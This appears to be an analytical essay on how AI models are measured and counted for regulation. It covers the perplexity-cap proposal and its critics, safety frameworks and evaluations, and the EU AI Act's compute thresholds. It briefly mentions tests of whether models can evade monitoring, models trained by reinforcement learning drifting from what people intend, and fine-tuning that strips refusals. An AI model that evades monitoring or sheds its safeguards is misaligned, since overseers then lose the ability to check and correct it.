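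OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no benchmarks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given 1/4 to both. Lower is better. The log-perplexity of a model after its first stage of training, on ordinary text, is its pretraining loss.

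Pachocki's reason is that the many techniques used to build AI products mostly "harness" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of text. If so, perplexity measures something more basic than any list of tests. OpenAI published figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

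Perplexity measures how well a model does one task, predicting text, and doesn't describe the whole model. The task is unusually general, since predicting the end of a proof takes different skills from predicting the end of a joke. But the result is an average over one collection of text, so two models can have the same average even if one predicts programs better and the other predicts contracts better. Any two networks that assign the same probabilities also have the same perplexity, however different their weights and internal algorithms are, so perplexity doesn't describe every structure in the weights.

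Pretraining loss describes an earlier version of the model than the one people use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures that Kaplan uses to argue against a limit based on loss alone. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

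| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's data similarly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's progress in those years came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

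Someone who wanted to limit what models can do would need to know how much of their potential a company had managed to harness, and perplexity doesn't measure that. This would be true even if, as Pachocki could reply, the later training only harnessed what the predictor already had. The experiments on reinforcement learning support that reply for some abilities and not for others.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much the omission matters, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public-weight models overall. On these figures, a cap on perplexity would cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap gave them a reason to put all their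 effort into later training.

Ivanov also gives an extreme example of cheating. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it can be arbitrarily capable. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan similarly worries that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. He also fears that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

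The measure can still be useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would do some good as part of a wider agreement, and they note that Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Apart from perplexity, his measures concern what finished models do, so he is proposing a broader set of tasks. Neither he nor Pachocki suggests describing a model by its full structure.

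### System cards and safety frameworks

In a system card, a company reports how it tested a model. In a safety framework, it states in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have certain dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. They then use their test results to make decisions about development and release.

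Nobody can test that ability directly, so evaluators use substitutes. In a threat simulation, novices attempt simulated versions of the key steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluators compare the two groups' success rates. This measures how well people do with the model's help, so the result depends on the novices' patience and skill at writing prompts as well as on the model's weights.

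Inferring what a model could do from such tests requires further assumptions. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is an early example. Its evaluators also tested versions of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide a model's knowledge. The company then released the model with stricter protections than its predecessors had. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was.

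On a strict total view, the version without refusals and the released version are different systems because their weights differ. The evaluators used one as evidence about the other, assuming that training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place. This assumption is sensible, and safety testing would be much weaker without it. But in relying on it, the evaluators grouped the two versions by their shared abilities and ignored the rest of their structure.

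The company's conclusion also went beyond the tasks it had tested. A task-relative description would list what the model did in each test, but "We can't rule it out" is a claim about what the same model might do for a more persistent or skilful user, including things no test has brought out. In this respect safety frameworks are closer to the total view, though only for a short list of dangers. The claim's reliability also depends on how well evaluators tried to bring those abilities out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

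### Purposes, capabilities and compute in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes AI systems differently from the general-purpose models inside them. It describes systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that ranks restaurants generally is not, even if both run the same software.

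The rule about changes of purpose is the clearest case of task-relative individuation in the law. A business that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider, even if it changes none of the system's weights. This is the same sort of change as moving the gate from the metal press to the burglar alarm.

This approach works badly for a model that can do thousands of things, most of which its provider never wrote down. The Act therefore defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide variety of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a provider can't avoid the definition by advertising a chatbot as a recipe helper. But the definition still refers to tasks and doesn't mention internal structure.

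The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This makes the category depend on other models, so the same weights could have high-impact capabilities one year and fall well short of the most advanced models three years later.

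Since capabilities are hard to measure, the law also relies on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a lower threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose at all. The indicative criterion is that training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets this criterion but can only transcribe speech still doesn't count, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

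Compute is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it describes how a company made a model, not what the model is or does. It also becomes a weaker guide to ability as training methods improve. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is compatible with the European presumption. California's frontier model law, however, applies only above 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes some of the world's most capable models if Anthropic counts operations the way the law does.

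The Commission's guidelines also address when a modified model counts as new. If another company modifies a general-purpose model, it becomes the provider of a new one only if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission presents this as an indicative threshold that it may revise. But further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much it changes the weights.

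Two companies could give the same model the same long course of extra training and end up with identical weights. The result is legally the old model if the original provider did the training, but may be a new one if an outsider did. This distinction makes sense as a way of deciding who has to write the documentation and answer for the risks, though it would be absurd as an account of computational identity.

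### One model in three versions

An insurance company might download a language model with 70 billion weights to sort customers' letters into complaints and enquiries. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. The company could then make a compressed copy of about 35 gigabytes by rounding each weight to 4 bits, and a third version by fine-tuning the original on its own correspondence. All three versions might sort a test set of 1,000 letters identically.

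| Basis of comparison | Original and compressed copy | Original and fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| sorting the test letters | same | same |
| perplexity on general text | slightly different | probably different |
| EU rule on modified models | same | same |
| exact weights | different | different |

The mailroom manager can treat the three versions as one system and buy the compressed copy because it runs on cheaper machines. This is reasonable as long as future letters resemble the test letters. But the test doesn't show whether rounding has made the model worse at a rare language, or whether fine-tuning has made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also doesn't show whether the three versions sort letters by the same algorithm.

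A safety tester would want a different criterion for whether a modified model counts as the same one. Rounding the weights mostly removes precision, so the original's results are a fair guide to what the compressed copy could do at its best, though the tester should still check its refusals. Fine-tuning can add abilities, which gives the tester more reason to repeat the tests. Measuring perplexity might detect a change without showing whether it was dangerous.

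The EU rule gives the same answer for both modified versions, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If the original learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of letters takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is 500,000 times too little to make a new model. Rounding the weights takes less still. This spares small businesses a great deal of paperwork, but even a very short course of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and a rule based on compute would not register it.

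If the company then used the original to assess the risk of individual applicants for health insurance, the system would be high-risk under the Act because of its new purpose, even though its weights were unchanged.

The company has three systems if they are counted by total structure. If it fine-tuned the model again every night, it would have a new system every morning, which is a practical form of the objection about computational equivalence. Still, if one version wrote something harmful to a customer, an investigator might need this level of detail to find the exact file that produced it. The investigator could identify the file by a digital fingerprint calculated from all its weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so it doesn't show how similar two versions are.
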